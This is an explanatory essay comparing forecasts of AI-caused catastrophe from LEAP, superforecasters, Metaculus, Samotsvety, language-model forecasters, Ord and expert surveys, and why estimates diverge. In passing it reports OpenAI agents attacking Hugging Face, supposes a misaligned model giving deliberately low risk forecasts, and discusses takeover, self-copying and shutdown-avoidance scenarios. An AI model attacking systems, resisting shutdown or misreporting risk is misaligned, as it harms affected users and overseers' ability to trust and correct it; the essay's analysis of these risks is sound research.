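The Forecasting Research Institute now repeats its questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares this idea to surveys that have asked professional forecasters about inflation and unemployment since the 1960s, showing how expectations change. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

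An early LEAP question asked respondents to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, and the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to call progress rapid may think it almost certain that the majority will call it something else. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI under two scenarios. The survey used the XPT's threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's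 answers for each scenario. The bottom row shows the experts' overall estimates, which the institute published separately.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Someone who believed that only these two scenarios were possible, and gave the rapid one a 25% chance, would have an overall estimate for 2050 of

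0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

which matches the table. The same weight gives 0.31% for 2030, which also fits, but only 4% for 2100. The mismatch doesn't mean that the experts were inconsistent, because there are other possible scenarios and medians don't combine as one person's probabilities do. But it suggests that the typical expert was far from assuming that progress would be rapid.

In both scenarios, most of the risk comes after 2030. Even if AI reaches the level of the best humans by then, the median expert sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe on this scale by the end of the decade. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's fear that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Part of the difference may be that these are different events, since people could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone.

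Rapid progress multiplies the median risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Respondents on both sides said this was because rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The factor of five doesn't show how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk, because respondents were comparing worlds that could differ in many ways. For example, AI might develop slowly because of technical obstacles that also make it easier to control, and a treaty wouldn't create those obstacles.

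These estimates also allow for some government action. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Forecasts for smaller disasters were far higher. LEAP asked about a single event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for the experts, 70% for the superforecasters and 35% for the public. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Both expert groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031, and even odds that it will come by 2035. For the experts, this implies about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 (0.62 × 50%).

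The superforecasters, who were much less worried than the experts in the XPT, were slightly more worried here, so their low estimates of extinction can't be due to a general belief that AI is harmless. The two questions differ in scale. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the lower threshold. The experts' medians of 62% and 2% imply that, if there is a smaller disaster by 2050, there is only about a 3% chance of a global catastrophe by then.

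LEAP also asked about democracy, which is relevant to anyone who counts lasting dictatorship as doom. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Those who gave higher figures argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. The 25% is five times the probability that the same experts gave to a mass-casualty catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, but it isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe, since countries have often recovered from dictatorship.

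### Metaculus, Samotsvety and smaller groups

The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part and rewards forecasters with points instead of money. Manifold is a prediction market that mostly uses play money, which traders can't spend elsewhere. Forecasting on Metaculus doesn't tie up savings that could earn interest, but people who correctly predict extinction still wouldn't be alive to benefit from their points. On real-money exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, the price of a long-range extinction contract could be distorted both because traders give up interest while they hold it and because they couldn't use their winnings if extinction happened.

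In 2024, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong competition records, quoted several Metaculus forecasts. One gave a 5% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100, the same as LEAP's experts gave in 2026. Another gave a 25% chance of an AI disaster with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage by 2032. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance (0.62 × 25%) of a much less severe event by 2031, so forecasters who agree about the largest catastrophes can still disagree about smaller ones.

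In the Samotsvety post that quotes these figures, six members of the group gave their own probabilities that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined these into 9.7% using the geometric mean of the odds, the method Bates used. The ordinary average is 17%.

One member's reasoning shows where a high figure can come from. This forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

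0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

The 70% includes wars in which AI plays a part, as well as misuse and takeover. Samotsvety counted a disaster under every heading it fitted, so a war between great powers fought with AI could count under both "war" and "AI". A million deaths is also only about 0.01% of humanity, so the 9.7% is very different from the group's p(doom).

Thirteen members of Samotsvety also gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe comes first. In a discussion of that forecast, one participant asked why it was about ten times the Metaculus estimate, then 2–2.5%. Another replied that Lifland, a Samotsvety member, had a record on Metaculus roughly as good as the site's combined forecast. If so, past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either number. Takeover is also a broader event than mass death, which may explain some of the gap.

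Another small group gave a higher estimate. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine "expert forecasters" who in 2023 estimated a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. With only nine people, the result depends heavily on whom the organisers invited.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

Asking people is slow and expensive, so in September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking language models. Harford cites forecasts from this project, whose correct name is the Automated AI Risk Outlook. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The main forecast is the median of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and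 Opus 5 from Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results for 10 September. The event is again the death of at least 10% of humanity, so readers can compare these results with the other groups' forecasts without adjusting the definition. A dash means the sources used here for that group give no figure.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
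|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | — | 2.13% |
| Metaculus, 2024 | — | — | 5% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both must be between 4.5% and 7.5%, which means that every model except Opus 5 roughly agreed. Two weeks later, Harford reported a figure of less than 5% for 2050. The difference probably comes from a later weekly run, since the median would fall below 5% if one of the middle two models lowered its forecast by a little over two points.

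The models' figure for 2050 is three times that of LEAP's experts. One possible reason is that the experts answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, while the models were run afterwards. Another is that the models learn from what people write, which includes many high estimates reported as being about the wrong event. For example, the institute's own launch post says that Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction, but he was talking about things going "really, really badly". A model's forecast isn't an independent check on LEAP's results or the public statements of people like Hinton if the model has read them.

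The case for trusting the models rests on their accuracy on other questions. Forecasting Research Institute researchers report that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a collection of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that Metaculus's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May. By November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. All of these comparisons use questions that resolve soon, so the models, like the superforecasters in 2022, have a good short-range record but no long-range one.

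The models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested this about a year earlier, and the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. This matters for one of AIRO's results, which is conditional. Each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, then estimated the risk if progress was faster than it expected, at the 75th percentile of its forecast. Under that condition, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

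Unlike a human panel, AIRO also has the problem that its forecasters are examples of the technology they are assessing. A model with aims its developers didn't intend might have a reason to give a low estimate, and its record on elections and share prices wouldn't reveal that reason.

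## How much of all catastrophic risk is put down to AI, and to which causes within AI?

Forecasters in LEAP and the XPT estimated the risk of catastrophe from any cause as well as from AI, so their answers show how much of the total risk they attribute to AI. The best-known comparison of this kind is by the philosopher Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10.

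### Ord's table

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as lasting dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
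| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

AI's 1 in 10 is 60% of the total risk of 1 in 6. However, the individual rows add up to about 19%, while 1 in 6 is about 17%, and AI is only 53% of the larger sum. Adding the rows double-counts futures in which more than one danger strikes. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is about 18%, and rounding can explain the remaining difference.

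Ord discussed the table in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He called the numbers his own subjective estimates and didn't claim the evidence in the book would compel readers to accept them. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher.

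The estimates for natural risks have the firmest basis. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries, and if nature had posed a 1% risk in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would be

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 500 million

so the natural risk per century must be far below 1%. Ord put engineered pandemics more than 300 times higher than natural ones because someone may design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible, whereas evolution favours pathogens that spread.

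There is no record comparable to humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival from which to estimate AI risk. Ord estimated a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity will lose control of its future. Multiplying these gives 10%. He didn't derive either probability from data.

Ord's 1 in 6 estimate also allows for people's efforts to reduce the risks. He expected near misses with AI and engineered pathogens to make people take the risks more seriously. If humanity mostly kept ignoring the risks, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. He didn't divide the 1 in 3 among causes, so AI's share of it could be larger or smaller than 60%.

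According to the caption of Ord's table, each estimate shows the right order of magnitude and "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the other risks stayed the same, AI would account for 27% of the sum of the rows if its risk were three times lower, and 77% if it were three times higher. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by a writer using the name MichaelA, argues that even a factor of three sounds surprisingly precise for this subject.

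MichaelA also couldn't tell what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord wrote mostly about an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future that AI controls. If the 1 in 10 estimate excludes these two, AI's share should be higher. A permanent dictatorship that relies on AI might instead belong with the dystopias in the 1 in 50 row.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming, and the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. He considered the developments in AI mixed. He found it encouraging that language models aren't inherently agents with goals, that they learn a great deal about human values from what people write, and that governments had started to take the risk seriously.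 But the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates heavily and didn't think any of the risks had moved far enough to change them.

### Shares in the forecasting studies

| Who | Event | From AI | From any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 17% | 60% |
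| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2% | — | About 30% |

The XPT's share is approximate because it is one median divided by another. The same calculation would be less reliable for the experts, because their 3% for AI comes from AI specialists and their 6% for all causes comes from experts in every field.

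The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in LEAP by calculating each respondent's ratio and then taking the median. Its results also suggest why AI's share depends so much on the speed of progress. With rapid progress, causes other than AI account for about 5 percentage points of the 15% total risk. With slow progress, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5 points for other causes. The experts apparently expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

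AI's share also depends on which kind of catastrophe is counted. Nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity, but Ord knew of no scientific account of how a war with today's arsenals would cause extinction. Counting only existential catastrophes therefore removes much of the risk from nuclear war, but probably less of the risk from AI. If so, LEAP's experts would give AI a larger share of existential risk than the 67% they gave it for mass death.

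AI can account for a large share of existential risk even if the risk from AI is small. Someone who attributed 90% of all existential risk to AI could still put the risk from AI at one in a thousand, if they thought all other risks combined were even smaller.

### One disaster under two headings

Any division of risk among causes has to deal with disasters that have more than one. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen and the resulting pandemic kills a billion people, the disaster belongs under both "AI" and "pandemics". Take a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up as follows:

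| Catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI acting against people's wishes | 4% |
| Pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI | 3% |
| Pandemic without AI | 2% |
| Nuclear war without AI | 1% |

If she counts the AI-designed pandemic as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, the shares are 70% for AI, 50% for pandemics and 10% for nuclear war, which add up to 130%. If she counts it only as a pandemic, AI's share falls to 40%, although she hasn't changed her mind about what will happen.

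She could also ask how much of the risk would disappear without AI. If half of the terrorists who use AI would have succeeded without it, AI adds 5.5 points (4 plus 1.5), or 55% of the total. This figure is the most useful for deciding how much restricting AI would help, but it is the hardest to estimate, because it requires imagining how people would work without a technology they now use for almost everything.

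In his 2024 talk, for example, Ord said that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities, but he discussed this under pandemics rather than AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues that AI risk doesn't belong to any single domain, because AI now affects biology, cyberattacks and nuclear stability.

LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, and respondents interpreted that causal link differently. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share rejected this and saw the other dangers as substantial risks of their own. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which catastrophes to attribute to AI rather than about what will happen.

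### Estimates that cover only one route

A similar problem arises within AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several ways of dividing up the dangers and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. One scheme lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Another lists malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Neither has a separate category for power concentration. Under the first scheme, a coup by people with obedient AI systems would probably count as misuse, and a gradual shift of wealth and influence to the owners of AI as a structural risk.

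Many of the best-known estimates cover only misalignment or something close to it, including Carlsmith's 5%, the takeover estimates from Christiano, Shlegeris and MacAskill, and the 30% median in Bensinger's survey. Bengio's 20% also covers misuse. Someone who gives 10% for misalignment may therefore agree with someone who gives 20% for all AI causes combined.

Power concentration has the fewest separate estimates. LEAP's forecasts of how many large economies will become authoritarian come closest, but they don't require AI to be the cause.

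### The survey of risk scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020 for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

Three of the scenarios involve misalignment. In one, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these eventually fail in ways that leave humanity extinct or powerless. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, until people permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios are a war that wouldn't have become a catastrophe without AI, and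 deliberate misuse outside such a war.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, which is more than the sum of their separate medians. That can happen because respondents who thought one of the three unlikely often gave more weight to another.

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

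If half of the risk comes from misalignment, someone who also accepts Carlsmith's original 5% should put the total risk from AI at about 10%. This conversion is rough, because few respondents may have held the median view, and Carlsmith's estimate has a deadline that the survey lacked.

The survey doesn't show how much of the risk comes from power concentration, which respondents could have counted as misuse, war or "other". The high figure for "other" is also hard to interpret, because most of the scenarios described in respondents' comments had never appeared in public. The answers predate ChatGPT, and by 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the single hostile AI scenario since joining the field, so the division of risk among causes was already changing.

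A reader tried to use the survey to compare the value of different kinds of work, such as alignment and international cooperation. Clarke replied that no field addresses only one scenario. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and misalignment less likely. Work on a scenario that accounts for 10% of the risk can therefore deserve attention because it may also reduce the other 90%.

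### The MIT Delphi study

The largest recent comparison of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

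The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. Experts answered once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective ones.

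These are the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity, and for misalignment:

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
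| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. LEAP's median expert, by contrast, gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the number in LEAP's definition, and a large enough financial loss counts even if nobody dies. A loss of $100 billion is about 60% of what Hurricane Katrina cost, by Carlsmith's comparison. A cyberattack that shut down several large banks could cost that much without threatening humanity's survival. Metaculus's 25% for an AI disaster by 2032, which also had a low threshold, is close to the study's highest figures.

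The higher figures are also conditional on nobody taking new measures, and they are means, whereas LEAP's are medians. Specialists rated the risks in their own fields, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more concerned than other experts would be. The answer format may also have raised the figures, since someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last one without considering whether the chance is 5% or 0.1%.

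News reports made the results sound worse than they were. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions", and mentions only later that a financial loss would also have counted.

Nor can readers add the probabilities together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

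1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

but if the same disasters accounted for all of them, it would be 10%. The study didn't ask for the combined probability, and it warns against assuming that it is high. The overlap is considerable. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and the first of these also includes misaligned systems.

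The study gives little reason to rank misuse, power concentration and misalignment in that order. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons (15–28%) and power centralisation (12–25%) mostly overlap, and the misalignment figure is close to both. "Power centralisation" also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is far more likely than a small group taking lasting control over everyone else. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which shows the scale the study used, rates the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as only "severe", one level below catastrophic. The catastrophic level required something like a global collapse of democracy or a dictatorship that nobody could remove. The 18% combines that outcome with $100 billion losses, and the experts gave no separate probability for either.

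## Who gives high numbers and who gives low ones?

People who work on AI safety usually give higher probabilities of catastrophe than other AI researchers, and superforecasters usually give lower ones. The median was 25% among leaders of the safety field at the 2026 summit and 10% among the researchers in ESPAI's latest round. The XPT's superforecasters gave 0.38%, but only for extinction. A few studies have looked for other differences between worried and unworried people, such as what they have read and how fast they expect the world to change.

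### Familiarity with safety research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Most of the 1,090 people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Despite its title, the paper gives no p(doom) figures for the respondents. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 and said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety.

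Beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the other outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the first outlook also wanted AGI sooner.

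These are clusters of beliefs rather than two camps of people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a weak correlation, so many people could hold one belief without the other. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about 20% must have agreed with both. Views were also mixed in ESPAI's much larger sample. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought advanced AI more likely to turn out well than badly, but Grace and colleagues report that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

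Field's respondents differed most by profession. These are their average ratings:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

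The professions nearly agree that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they disagree far more about whether people could still switch it off. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, though, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

People who knew less about AI safety also tended to be less worried. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23²). With roughly 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to −0.4. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

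The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% (about four of 26) agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the 15% to 21% (4 of 19), so their presence would explain some of the gap but not most of it.

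ESPAI found a similar pattern in a sample 25 times as large. Grace and colleagues write that participants who had thought more about AI risks "seem to give higher numbers". AI Impacts also found that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the usual 5% median. These findings are compatible, because so many people answered exactly 5% that groups can differ and still have the same median.

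The link between familiarity and concern appears in two surveys but not in a third, of a Harvard audience in March 2026. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the arguments for AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. This may be because the event was about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so people who knew little about AI risk and weren't worried by it had no particular reason to come. Their absence would make a link between knowledge and worry much harder to see.

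### Does learning about the risk cause concern?

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. If so, teaching researchers the concepts should make them more concerned. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if concern came first. People who find the basic argument alarming have a reason to keep reading and learn technical terms such as "instrumental convergence", while those who find it silly will probably soon stop. Some people may also have picked up both the concern and the terms from friends or colleagues.

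Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning and engineering than the others. The correlation therefore settles little, because a sceptic could just as well use this result to argue that concern comes from not knowing how AI systems work.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so only a large effect would have been visible. Five minutes of reading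 is also a poor test of how years of study might affect concern.

The Harvard event was longer. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men wrote together, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event. These are the changes in their estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment:

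| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event was less persuasive than the change in the median suggests. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but six in ten people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Two people account for the fall among experts.

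This is better evidence than a correlation that hearing the arguments can raise a newcomer's estimate. But there was no comparison group, and nobody asked the listeners again a month later. Some may have felt they should give a higher number after an hour with a speaker who expects everyone to die. A persuasive talk by LeCun might have lowered their estimates just as much. Most writing that uses terms like "instrumental convergence" is by people who worry about AI, so even if studying that writing raises concern, the reason could be that the arguments are good or that readers hear mostly one side.

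The high starting figures also don't show what people at Harvard think. Only 25 of the 89 were students, academics or university staff, and all of them had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The survey also asked, using the wording of earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed since those polls, but a gap of more than 50 points from the university's own students suggests strong self-selection. Unlike ESPAI's version, the probability question also told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the answers further.

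### AI companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what happens if AI takes over AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until it no longer needs people. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities.

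Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, but several academics saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

The interviewees offered several explanations. People inside the companies said they had watched AI improve for years and seen one objection after another fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember the field's broken promises, and one said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Outsiders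 should give company researchers' views extra weight if those researchers are more confident because they have seen more, but have no such reason to if the companies simply hire believers. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and 25 interviews can't establish how much each contributes.

The study's divide between companies and universities doesn't show a divide between high and low p(doom), because nobody in the study gave a probability of catastrophe, and someone could expect an intelligence explosion to go well. The divide also rests on one small, non-random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts.

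Larger surveys don't confirm such a divide. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Most ESPAI respondents weren't exposed to the excitement inside the leading companies, yet their median answer gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about even odds of being broadly correct. In Field's earlier survey, people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated. These results can all be right, because "industry" covers everyone from OpenAI's staff to an engineer who improves a shop's recommendations.

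Evidence about nationality is just as mixed. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies just want to use AI to make money. But ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI sooner than others did and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Many of them may now work elsewhere, and the group covers Asia as a whole, not just China. Still, ESPAI's result deserves more weight because it comes from a large survey, while the professor was giving personal impressions.

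### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of people who are concerned about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it. It reports on a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned people were all experts, and the organisers found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

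The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments during the project. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general or confirm the XPT's gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

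Laziness and misunderstanding don't seem to explain the continued disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival "requires many things to go right".

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry somewhat less. The organisers calculated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of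 the gap between the two groups' estimates, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

Measuring the gap between high and low estimates in percentage points hides how much a sceptic's view might change. If a sceptic's estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would shrink by only about one point.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work. They disagreed about what happens afterwards, and how quickly. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The two groups might therefore seem to almost agree if asked for a p(doom)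 with no deadline and a broad definition.

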